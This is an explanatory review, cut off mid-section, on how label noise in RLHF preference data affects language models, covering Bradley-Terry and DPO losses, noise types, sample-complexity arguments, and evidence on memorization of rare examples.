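# Does label noise in preference data matter most for rare, high-stakes model behaviors?

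## How preference labels train a model, and what counts as noise

A large language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing. Its developers then adjust it using comparisons, in which a person or another AI model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. This practice, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), strongly influences how a chatbot explains a tax form or turns down a request for a poison recipe. Many of the marks are wrong, and researchers disagree about how much these errors, called label noise, matter. The errors may mostly cancel out, or they may do the most damage in situations that are rare in the data and where a mistake by the model causes serious harm.

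### From a judgment to a training signal

Each item of preference data is a pair of responses to the same prompt, with a label for which response is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, gives an everyday example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbots. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer.

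Safety pairs have the same form. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) includes an example from HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In the prompt, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The labeler chose the response "Sure, what's your question?" over a polite refusal.

To learn from such pairs, developers usually train a reward model, which gives each response a score. Write *r(x, y)* for the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, *y_w* for the response the labeler chose and *y_l* for the other. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

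$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 points gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing this loss over *n* pairs:

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

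Under this formula, each label pushes the gap between the two scores toward the response it favors, with a force equal to one minus the probability the model already gives that label. If the model scores the truly better response 4 points higher, a correct label pushes with a force of 0.02 and a reversed one with a force of 0.98. On pairs that careful judges would all decide the same way, the two forces balance at a gap of log((1−ε)/ε), where ε is the share of reversed labels. The better response still scores higher, by about 3.9 points if 2% of labels are reversed and 1.4 points if 20% are.

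The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 10 points to every score doesn't change it. The model can therefore learn from a pair that one response is better than the other, but not whether either is acceptable.

In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model π on the pairs themselves, comparing it with a fixed reference copy π_ref:

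$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right]\right)$$

It uses the same loss, but the score is how much more probable the response has become since training began, scaled by a constant β.

### Flip rates: uniform, class-dependent, instance-dependent

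Label noise is any difference between the recorded label and the label the intended standard would give. The flip rate is the probability that a label is reversed. Types of noise differ in what the flip rate depends on.

Under uniform noise, every label in a clean dataset flips with the same probability ε. Im and Li (2025) model mislabeling this way in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*

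Under class-dependent noise, the flip rate depends only on the true label. For example, a moderator labeling single responses might mark 10% of unsafe responses as safe but only 1% of safe responses as unsafe. When annotators compare a pair of responses, the true label is either "first" or "second", so class-dependent noise is a bias toward one position on the screen.

The flip rate of instance-dependent noise varies with the content. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two pairs of responses. In one, the user asks to move a meeting to 10 AM and one response moves it to 2 PM, so labelers are unlikely to choose wrongly. In the other, one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy. Both are reasonable, so labelers disagree. Real noise seems to be mostly instance-dependent. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, reports that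 a statistical test on Clothing1M, a large set of clothing photographs, ruled out noise independent of the content. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists fatigue, lack of expertise, and AI judges that favor long but false answers as causes of noise in preference data, and these would also affect some pairs more than others.

Noise in this sense comes on top of whatever doubt the question itself carries. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, keep the two apart. Let η(x) be the probability that a label drawn under the intended standard is positive, which may itself lie between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the flip rate. The probability of a positive label in the recorded data is then

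$$\bar\eta(x) = (1-f(x))\,\eta(x) + f(x)\,(1-\eta(x))$$

A recorded 60–40 split therefore doesn't show on its own whether labelers faithfully answered a close question or got a clear one wrong 40% of the time.

Menon and colleagues assume that f(x), the probability that a label is wrong, stays below one half for every x. Systematic error violates this assumption because most labelers make the same mistake on the same kind of pair. Collecting more labels then makes the majority vote less accurate. If labelers err independently 20% of the time, a majority of five is wrong about 6% of the time. If they err 70% of the time, the majority is wrong about 84% of the time. High agreement doesn't rule out systematic error. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who run or do annotation. They warn that labelers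 can agree with one another while misreading the concept in the same way.

### Slips, disagreements and answers to another question

All of this assumes that there is an intended standard for the labels. A label that looks wrong may be a mistake, an honest difference of opinion, or a correct answer to an unintended question, and each needs a different remedy.

Slips are the simplest kind of noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people in the PRISM dataset who had rated an identical exchange more than once and changed their score by at least 15 points out of 100. They found 44 such cases and judged that 25 reflected no real preference. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's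 safety controls and 0 to a paraphrase of it.

In that second dataset, less consistent raters were also more permissive, so their inconsistency wasn't just random noise. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) traced disagreements between labelers to matters such as formatting, personal taste, and which of two styles of refusal is better. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts variation as noise only when it comes from mistakes or unclear instructions, and as signal when it comes from people's beliefs and experience. That seems right for questions about tone, but it fits less well for questions about weapons, where a developer has usually picked a policy and wants labels that follow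 it. A label that contradicts the policy is then noise relative to that policy, even if it reflects the labeler's sincere view.

Bad labels are hardest to spot when labelers answer a different question from the one intended, because consistency checks cannot catch labelers who are careful, consistent and in full agreement with colleagues. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person reads as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. The Warren pair may be another example. Its label is defensible as a judgment of which response is more obliging, but backwards as a judgment of which is safer.

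Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, designed their data collection around this problem. Their labelers ranked each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also marked each response as safe or unsafe on its own. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", a full, well-organized answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness, but a single label could record only one of those rankings.

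The separate safe-or-unsafe mark matters because the safer of two responses can still be unsafe. Kumar and colleagues ran an AI judge over 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which the label marks the safer response, and the judge found 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe. Their counts imply that it found both responses unsafe in about 82% of pairs and only the chosen one unsafe in about 0.3%, so they overstate the problem when they describe the labels as effectively inverted. The labels are mostly right about which response is less bad. They become noise when a developer trains on them as if every chosen response were an example to imitate, and the Bradley-Terry loss can't correct this because it depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Dai and colleagues address this by adding terms to the loss that make a score of zero the boundary between safe and unsafe.

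The same response can be safe under one careful safety standard and unsafe under another. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for applying written safety policies, relabeled PKU-SafeRLHF under a stricter rubric. The labels that changed were mainly for borderline cases, in which neutral factual material could still help someone do harm. Whether the old or new label is wrong depends on which policy the developer intended.

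### Rare is one thing, high-stakes another

A tail case is a kind of situation with few examples in the training data. A high-stakes behavior is one where a single failure, or a few, causes serious harm. These are different properties, though they are often conflated. Requests for a villanelle in Latin are rare but harmless to get wrong, while a wrong answer to a common question about drug doses can kill someone.

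In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from more than 736 clinicians on the answers of 13 language models. On questions that required reading an electrocardiogram, the clinicians found a clinically relevant failure of accuracy or harmlessness in 89.9% of responses. They found almost none in general surgery and endocrinology. These figures measure model failures, not label errors, and the mix of questions differed between specialties. Still, reading electrocardiograms is routine hospital work, so the danger there has little to do with rarity, and an average over all specialties would hide it.

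A simple product keeps the properties apart. For each kind of situation,

$$\text{damage} = \text{frequency} \times \text{error probability} \times \text{cost of an error}$$

Take a model whose interactions are almost all of a common kind, with one in a thousand a tail case:

| Kind of case | Frequency | Error probability | Cost of an error | Expected damage per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
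| Common | 0.999 | 1% | 1 | about 0.01 |
| Tail | 0.001 | 20% | 1,000 | 0.2 |

The tail case contributes about twenty times as much damage as everything else together, but this ranking depends on the assumption that a tail error does 1,000 units of damage. With these frequencies and error rates, the tail contributes the most only if an error there does more than about 50 times as much damage as an ordinary one. If a tail error did 10 units of damage, the tail would contribute 0.002, about a fifth as much as everything else.

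The frequency entry refers to how often a case comes up in use, which can differ from its share of the training pairs. The error probability entry refers to the trained model, which may fail in a tail case because the labels were bad or because there were too few of them. The damage due to noise is the part that clean labels would have removed. If the model would still fail 18% of the time with perfect labels, noise accounts for 0.02 of the 0.2. That is still more than the total damage from common cases, but it is a much weaker reason to spend money on relabeling.

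High stakes also change what a model has to learn. Menon and colleagues proved that when flip rates stay below one half, noisy and clean labels agree on whether a positive label is more likely than not. But the noise shifts every other threshold. Suppose a system should block any response with more than a 5% chance of being harmful. In the noisy data, that cutoff becomes about 6% with a flip rate of 1%, and 23% with a flip rate of 20%. A developer who doesn't know the flip rate for that kind of case can't set the cutoff correctly, however much data there is.

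### Three views

Some researchers expect noise to average out. A theorem by Im and Li supports this, showing that with enough data and clearly distinct preferences, the error on new pairs stays near zero even as the flip rate rises. Others expect noise to do most harm in rare cases, where there are few correct labels to offset a handful of wrong ones and the model may memorize the wrong ones. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) found that a standard correction that works for often-seen examples can fail for rarely seen ones. A third view is that rarity doesn't matter, because the errors that remain no matter how much data is collected are the ones most labelers share.

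The dispute is partly over whether labels are flipped more often in rare cases, and whether the errors there are random or mostly go in one direction. It is also about learning, since a model that generalizes from common cases may not need many clean labels for rare ones. Another question is whether errors that are rare in the reward model stay rare once the language model is trained to score highly. Any ranking of the harms also depends on an estimate of how severe each one is, which no preference dataset contains.

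## The case that label noise averages out

Under uniform noise, a tired labeler is as likely to click the wrong button on a question about pasta as on a request for a poison recipe. Each wrong label trains the model toward the worse response, but correct labels are more common, so with enough data the model still learns to prefer the better one. On this view, a developer with noisy labels should mostly collect more labels, and rare or dangerous cases need no special treatment.

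### Why uniform flips keep the better response ahead

Take two responses, A and B, and let *p* be the probability that a label drawn under the intended standard favors A. With the same flip rate *e* for every pair, Menon and colleagues' formula gives the probability that a recorded label favors A:

$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply this formula to preference data. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

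$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

As long as *e* is below one half, 1 − 2*e* is positive, so A wins a majority of recorded labels exactly when it would win a majority of intended ones. If 90% of intended labels favor A, then 74% of recorded labels favor A at a flip rate of 20%, and 58% at a flip rate of 40%. At a flip rate of 50%, every pair splits evenly, and above that the majority reverses.

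The same algebra applies to whole models. If a model picks the wrong response on a share *R* of pairs, it disagrees with the noisy labels on an expected share of *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*R*. The model with the lowest true error therefore has the lowest expected disagreement with the noisy labels. Diochnos (2026), in the survey *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses this to explain why choosing the model that best fits the noisy labels still works under random flips.

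Averaging over noisy labels preserves the order of the responses but not the strength of the preference, which matters because a language model samples its responses instead of always giving the best one. In the standard setup, the ideal trained model gives each response its starting probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the reward and β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If 20% of labels are flipped, the reward gap on a clear-cut pair is about 1.4 points. With β = 1, that gap multiplies the odds of the better response by only 4, so a model that began with even odds would still choose the worse one a fifth of the time. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by about a million. Averaging can therefore produce reliable behavior from noisy labels, but only if the penalty is weak enough.

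### The price in labels

Flipping a fraction *e* of the labels shrinks the majority's margin to 1 − 2*e* times its original size. Random variation in an average of *n* labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels to keep the same ratio of margin to random variation. That is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are flipped, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

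For example, suppose 60% of intended labels favor A. If no labels are flipped, a majority vote needs about 65 labels to pick A 95% of the time. It needs about 185 if 20% are flipped and about 1,700 if 40% are.

Chowdhury and colleagues find the same cost for a version of DPO that corrects its loss for a known flip rate. They prove that the shortfall in reward relative to the best policy is at most on the order of

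$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of parameters. Keeping this bound constant as *e* rises requires *n* to grow as 1/(1 − 2*e*)². The proof assumes a simplified kind of policy and a starting model that already covers the relevant range of responses. A better algorithm can't remove the cost in general. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that, for classification with random flips, even a learner running on a quantum computer needs a number of examples that grows by this factor.

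By the same rule, 100,000 labels are equivalent to about 36,000 clean ones if 20% are flipped, and to about 4,000 if 40% are flipped.

Developers rarely collect dozens of labels on one pair, so the averaging view relies on the reward model pooling evidence from pairs it treats as similar. For example, labels on thousands of different cooking questions can together train it to recognize a good cooking answer.

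### Image classifiers trained on mostly wrong labels

Early evidence that neural networks can average out noise came from image recognition. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added a fixed number of randomly labeled examples for each correctly labeled image, mostly by reusing the same images. They trained networks on this mixture and tested them on correctly labeled data.

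On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a small convolutional network reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. About 11 of every 101 labels in that training set were correct, compared with 10.1 if every label had been random. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, a larger network reached 85% with 10 random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, which has many more classes, the right answer was among the network's top five guesses over 70% of the time with 5 random labels per clean one. The simplest network tested on MNIST reached only 40% at the highest noise level, so tolerance to noise depended on the model as well as the data.

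Rolnick and colleagues also tested an explanation, that label noise averages out within each training batch. Each update to the network uses the average gradient over a batch of examples. Gradients from random labels point in different directions and roughly cancel, while gradients from correct labels add up. As expected, larger batches made training more tolerant of noise. When the researchers used a loss that imitated an infinitely large batch, accuracy didn't fall as noise rose.

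The amount of data needed roughly follows the inverse-square rule. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels per clean one, and 10,000 when there were 50. The total training set therefore grew 23-fold, from 22,000 to 510,000 examples. The clean share of the data fell by a factor of 4.6, so the rule predicts about a 21-fold increase.

Two features of the design used by Rolnick and colleagues made averaging easier. First, they kept the number of clean labels constant while they added noise, and they found that losing correct examples does more harm than gaining wrong ones. In a preference dataset of fixed size, every flipped label replaces a correct one. Second, the correct label remained the most common one for every class. In a separate experiment with 20 noisy labels per clean one, they steered the wrong labels toward particular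 wrong digits, and accuracy held up until the most common wrong digit was nearly as frequent as the right one. Researchers still dispute how far the main result applies to errors that lean in one direction.

### Language models trained on flipped preferences

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran an early test of this kind on language models. They first trained a large reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller model, T5-Large, then wrote pairs of responses for two tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, and replying helpfully in a conversation. The reward model's scores determined the correct label for each pair, and Gao and colleagues corrupted those labels in three ways:

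- Random noise flipped every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise drew each label at random, with a flip more likely when the two scores were close.
- Gaussian noise added a random error to each score before comparing them, which also mostly affected close pairs.

They trained T5-Large on the result with DPO and measured its win rate, meaning how often the reward model scored its responses above the untrained version's.

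On both tasks the win rate stayed above 50% with 45% of the labels wrong, and fell below 50% only when the labels were pure chance. But a model can beat its starting point and still be far worse than one trained on clean labels. The win rate also fell faster at higher noise levels. Below 30% noise, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered it by less than 10 points, but above 40% the drop was 20 to 30 points. The inverse-square rule predicts this pattern, because going from 10% to 20% flips removes less than half of a dataset's value, while going from 40% to 45% removes three quarters. On safety data, *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) also reports a pronounced drop in standard DPO's win rate as random flips rose from 0 to 40%.

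Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three types of noise when the overall noise rate was the same. This supports the averaging view, since real labelers probably make more mistakes on close pairs. But all three types gave the better response at least an even chance of winning every comparison, so the experiment didn't include any kind of pair that labelers usually get wrong.

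Newer experiments apply the idea to reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B to solve short Python exercises. With probability *e*, they inverted the test results for the model's whole group of attempts at an exercise. A true reward of *r* then becomes *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*r* on average, the same formula as for preference labels. The model scored 0.890 on held-out exercises when trained with clean rewards. Its score stayed within 1 point of that at flip rates up to 20%, was about 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the small differences at rates up to 30%, and the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points.

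Plesner and colleagues resampled the noise each time the model trained on an exercise, so an exercise with inverted results in one round usually had correct ones in the next. A wrong answer key stays wrong in every round. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) varied the share of wrong annotations in the training data and found that accuracy on mathematics fell steadily as that share rose, with measurable losses at 20–30% and no safe threshold. Preference labels are more like answer keys, since repeated passes over a dataset repeat the same mistakes, so any averaging has to happen across different examples.

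Theorists disagree about whether more training makes up for the noise. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that noisy rewards change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, as long as the reward is better than chance. With half the signal, training takes about twice as long. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that a model trained on flipped rewards improves on its starting point but settles at a lower accuracy than it would with clean rewards, however long it trains. The difference seems to come from the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which the basic result in *Rate or Fate?* leaves out. If flips multiply the reward by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the fraction flipped, and the penalty stays the same, the model settles closer to where it began. In the simplest version of the objective, flipping 40% of rewards has the same effect as making the penalty five times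 as strong.

### Im and Li's guarantee

Im and Li offer the most direct theory of how label noise averages out in preference training. They describe each prompt by its embedding, the list of numbers the model computes just before choosing its output. They assume that the embeddings form two clusters on a sphere, with one answer correct in the first cluster and the opposite answer correct in the second. The parameter γ measures how tight the clusters are. They also assume that training stops after a limited number of steps, as it does in practice. The theorem covers DPO and several related losses.

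They analyze two kinds of noise. The mislabeling model is uniform noise with flip rate ε. In the uncertainty model, the correct label appears with probability

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r^*(y_w)-r^*(y_l)}{\omega}\right)$$

where *r\** is the true reward. Close pairs flip most often, and a larger ω brings every label nearer to a coin toss.

For mislabeling, the theorem states that with *N* labels and any flip rate up to

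$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

the share of new pairs that the model gets wrong is, with high probability, at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

Here *d* is the length of the embedding and *c* is a constant. The flip rate doesn't appear in the second expression, so noise below the limit doesn't raise the guaranteed error. More data moves the limit closer to one half. For loosely clustered data, Im and Li conclude that *N* must grow at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors. This is the same inverse-square dependence on 1 − 2ε, with an additional factor of 1/γ² for data that the model can't separate cleanly. A second theorem gives the same guarantee for the uncertainty model, using a corresponding flip rate and a small correction.

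The full theorem requires the centers of the clusters to be at least 157 degrees apart, which is nearly opposite. Another condition ties this angle to the amount of data, and together the two conditions require more than 26 billion labels. But in the Llama model that Im and Li tested, embeddings were about 140 units long, and the centers of the two clusters were about 5 units apart for one behavior and 18 for another, which suggests angles of only a few degrees. The theorem is therefore better evidence for how noise, data and separation trade off than for the error rate of any actual model.

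The experiments show that trade-off. Im and Li trained simple models on 200 to 2,000 examples from artificial clusters, with flip rates from 0 to 50%. Accuracy stayed high up to larger flip rates when the clusters were tighter or there were more examples. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on sets of statements that express a particular disposition. The model's embeddings separated the two kinds of statement well in the set about "willingness to make acausal trades" (deals between agents that never communicate), but less well in the set about "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy began its steady decline at a lower flip rate on the safety set. The same pattern appeared with three losses and both kinds of noise.

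On the safety set, models with better representations tolerated more label noise. The distance between the centers was 3.3 in a smaller Llama model, 5.1 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned version of that larger model, and noise tolerance rose in the same order. This adds some support for the averaging view beyond the algebra, because it suggests that better models may need fewer clean labels to learn the same distinction. However, two behaviors are too few to show that safety is generally harder to separate, and the experiment didn't test rarity because each behavior had its own dataset.

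### Where the argument can fail

Averaging needs enough labels for each kind of case, however large the whole dataset is. The table shows how often a majority vote gets a clear-cut question wrong, depending on how many labels bear on it:

| Labels for this kind of case | 10% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 1% | 6% | 32% |
| 21 | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 17% |
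| 101 | about 0% | about 0% | 2% |

These figures support the averaging view more than its critics might expect. At a flip rate of 20%, a majority vote of about twenty independent labels almost always answers a clear question correctly, so even quite rare cases can be safe from uniform noise. At 40%, a hundred labels still leave some risk of a wrong answer. Real training may do worse than a majority vote if the model memorizes individual labels. It may do better if what the model learns from common cases applies to rare ones, but common cases can also mislead it. A request for a dangerous synthesis may resemble thousands of ordinary chemistry questions for which a full answer is best, and the labels on those questions then push the model toward answering.

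The flip rate must also stay below one half for every kind of case, and a low overall rate doesn't guarantee that. Suppose labelers get 10% of ordinary pairs wrong but 70% of pairs about one subtle hazard, which makes up 2% of the data. The overall flip rate is only 11.2%, but for the hazard 1 − 2*e* is −0.4, so more data strengthens the wrong preference. Im and Li remark that when flip rates vary from one example to another, their theorem should apply with ε set to the average. That is reasonable if the errors are spread evenly through each cluster, but a low average can still include a small group of pairs with mostly wrong labels.

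Finally, most of this evidence measures success by an average. Im and Li define risk as the expected share of pairs the model gets wrong, Gao and colleagues report win rates, and Rolnick and colleagues report accuracy. An average is the right measure when all mistakes are about equally harmful, as in many low-stakes settings. But if one case in a thousand is dangerous, a model that gets all of those cases wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

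*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) gives an example of label noise whose damage barely shows in an ordinary average. Each training example matched a text with one that shared its preference and a distractor that was close in meaning but took the opposite stance. Swapping those two in 30% of the examples lowered accuracy from 68.6% to 67.8% on natural test cases and from 80.0% to 64.1% on a set of hard cases. The drop on natural cases was smaller partly because training without the swaps had improved accuracy there by only 3.4 points. But the loss was also smaller as a share of the improvement, since the model kept about three quarters of its gain on natural cases and only half on hard ones.

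However, hard cases are not necessarily dangerous ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model on labels that recorded, on a seven-step scale, how strongly people preferred one response. Replacing half of the labels with random ones, which reverses about a fifth of all labels, lowered the average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 0.843 to 0.757. The reasoning score fell from 0.804 to 0.619, but the safety score fell only from 0.897 to 0.878. With three quarters of the labels randomized, the safety score fell to 0.743. Moderate random noise therefore mostly averaged out on the benchmark's safety questions, but these may be fairly common types, and each figure comes from a single training run.

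## The case that label noise does most harm in rare cases

Averaging relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones, but a rare case may have only one or two labels. If the only label on an unusual hazard is wrong, there is no other label to correct it. The argument that noise does most harm in rare cases rests on this shortage and on the claim that accurate models tend to memorize the labels of rare examples, including the wrong ones.

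### Too few labels to outvote a mistake

When labelers err independently on 20% of pairs, the first few extra labels on a case help only slowly. With three labels, the majority is wrong if at least two of them are, which has probability

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 0.104$$

That is still about half the error rate of a single label. Going from one label to two doesn't help, because two labels disagree 32% of the time and breaking those ties with a coin toss leaves the error rate at 20%.

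The Bradley-Terry loss can also turn a single label into an extreme preference. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first response with the second, but only one of the first with the third. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the third response has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison even if the labeler faithfully applies the intended standard. If it wins, raising its score always makes the recorded label more probable, so training to completion pushes the score up without limit. A language model trained to maximize this learned reward would then always give the third response, even though its true reward is 0.

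If labelers also flip 20% of labels, the chance of this outcome rises from 27% to 36%. Real training stops long before scores become infinite, but the learned preference is still wrong. Zhu and colleagues propose gradually replacing the labels with the model's own predictions. This method learns from pairs with many comparisons and largely ignores those with few, so it discards correct labels on rare pairs along with wrong ones.

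### Why accurate models memorize rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave memorization a formal definition. Take a training set *S* and one example in it, with input *x_i* and label *y_i*. Train many models on *S* and many more on *S* without that example, then compare how often each group predicts the label:

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

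Here *A* is the training algorithm and *h* is a model it produces. If 95% of the models trained with the example predict its label, but only 15% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.8. The score is near 0 when models trained on the rest of the data already predict the label.

Feldman argues that near-optimal accuracy requires memorization when the data have a long tail. Most large datasets mix many subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A few are common and many are rare. The argument assumes that a learner can't reliably predict the label for some subpopulations until it has seen an example from them.

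In a training set of *n* examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. Some of these make up about 1/*n* of the data, so they will appear again in use, and learning the label of the single example improves accuracy on later examples from the same subpopulation. Others are so rare that they will probably never appear again, and learning their labels barely improves accuracy. The two kinds can't be told apart from one example, so a learner has to fit both to get the improvement from the first.

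A theorem puts a price on not doing so:

$$\text{error}(A) \;\ge\; \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ gets wrong}]$$

A singleton is an example whose subpopulation appears only once in the training data, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of such a subpopulation. Feldman works out a case with *n* = 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*, so each singleton that the model gets wrong adds about that much to the error rate. If the labels are binary, a learner that guesses on singletons has an error rate 4 percentage points above the best possible rate of 8.5%.

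The same reasoning applies to noisy labels. If 20% of labels are flipped and the learner has no other evidence, a singleton's label is still right 80% of the time, so the learner does best to follow it and gets one in five of these cases wrong. When a subpopulation has many examples, the learner can infer the right label from the other examples, and memorizing a wrong one only does harm.

A learner also can't easily tell a rare correct label from a mistake. Suppose a dataset contains thousands of chemistry questions on which labelers preferred a full answer, and one question about an obscure compound on which the labeler preferred a refusal. That labeler may have noticed a real hazard or clicked the wrong button. In either case the example would get a high memorization score, because a model trained on the other examples would predict the opposite label.

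In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticize existing methods for often treating unusual examples and wrong ones as the same thing. As a result, techniques that suppress the memorization of noise can also discard valid rare examples. The survey describes attempts to separate the two, for instance by checking whether different models agree about an example. A learner can therefore sometimes tell them apart, but it needs more than the label itself to do so.

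Feldman's theory gives every error equal weight. When a hazard makes up far less than 1/*n* of the data, where *n* is the number of training examples, memorizing its label barely improves average accuracy, even if misclassifying the hazard would be disastrous. The theory therefore explains why models memorize rare labels but doesn't identify which of those labels matter most.

### Tests on images and text

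Measuring memorization by removing one example at a time would take millions of training runs on a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, needed far fewer. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Every image was in some of the samples and missing from others, so they could estimate all the memorization scores at once.

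On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorization scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of equal size. The gap is modest, but the memorized set also included mislabeled images, and removing those should have improved accuracy.

Stronger evidence comes from pairs in which one training image noticeably improved predictions on one test image. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended on a single training image. When they removed all the training images in such pairs from CIFAR-100, overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of that loss came from the affected test images, on which accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

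Some of these pairs were near-duplicate photographs, but most were only similar. The experiment also removed examples instead of flipping their labels. It shows that accuracy on rare cases can depend on single examples, so mislabeling one of them could plausibly do at least as much damage as removing it.

Similar results hold for text, even with a pretrained model. In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) fine-tuned the small language model DistilBERT on three classification tasks. They estimated memorization by calculating how much a model's prediction would change if an example counted slightly less in training. In film reviews, 36% of the phrases in the most memorized negative sentences were positive, compared with 23% for all negative sentences and 15% for the least memorized. One of the most memorized sentences called a film "a monumental achievement in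 practically every facet of inept filmmaking".

On all three tasks, removing the most memorized examples lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. Pretraining therefore doesn't eliminate the need to memorize, at least for a small model with 10,000 or fewer training examples.

### Whether common or rare cases do more damage

If models memorize, wrong labels on common cases could still do more damage in total. In *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, Yang Liu extends Feldman's model to answer this. Take a kind of case that appears *l* times among *n* training examples, with an independent noisy label each time. Liu assumes that a memorizing model reproduces the proportions of those labels, so if one label in three is wrong, the model gives the wrong answer a third of the time. The error that this adds is at least on the order of

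$$\left(\frac{l}{n}\right)^2 \times w \times \text{noise rate}$$

where *w* is the share of the data made up of cases with about the same frequency. For a case that appears once, Liu's exact bound is zero and therefore uninformative, and Feldman's theorem gives a cost on the order of 1/*n* instead.

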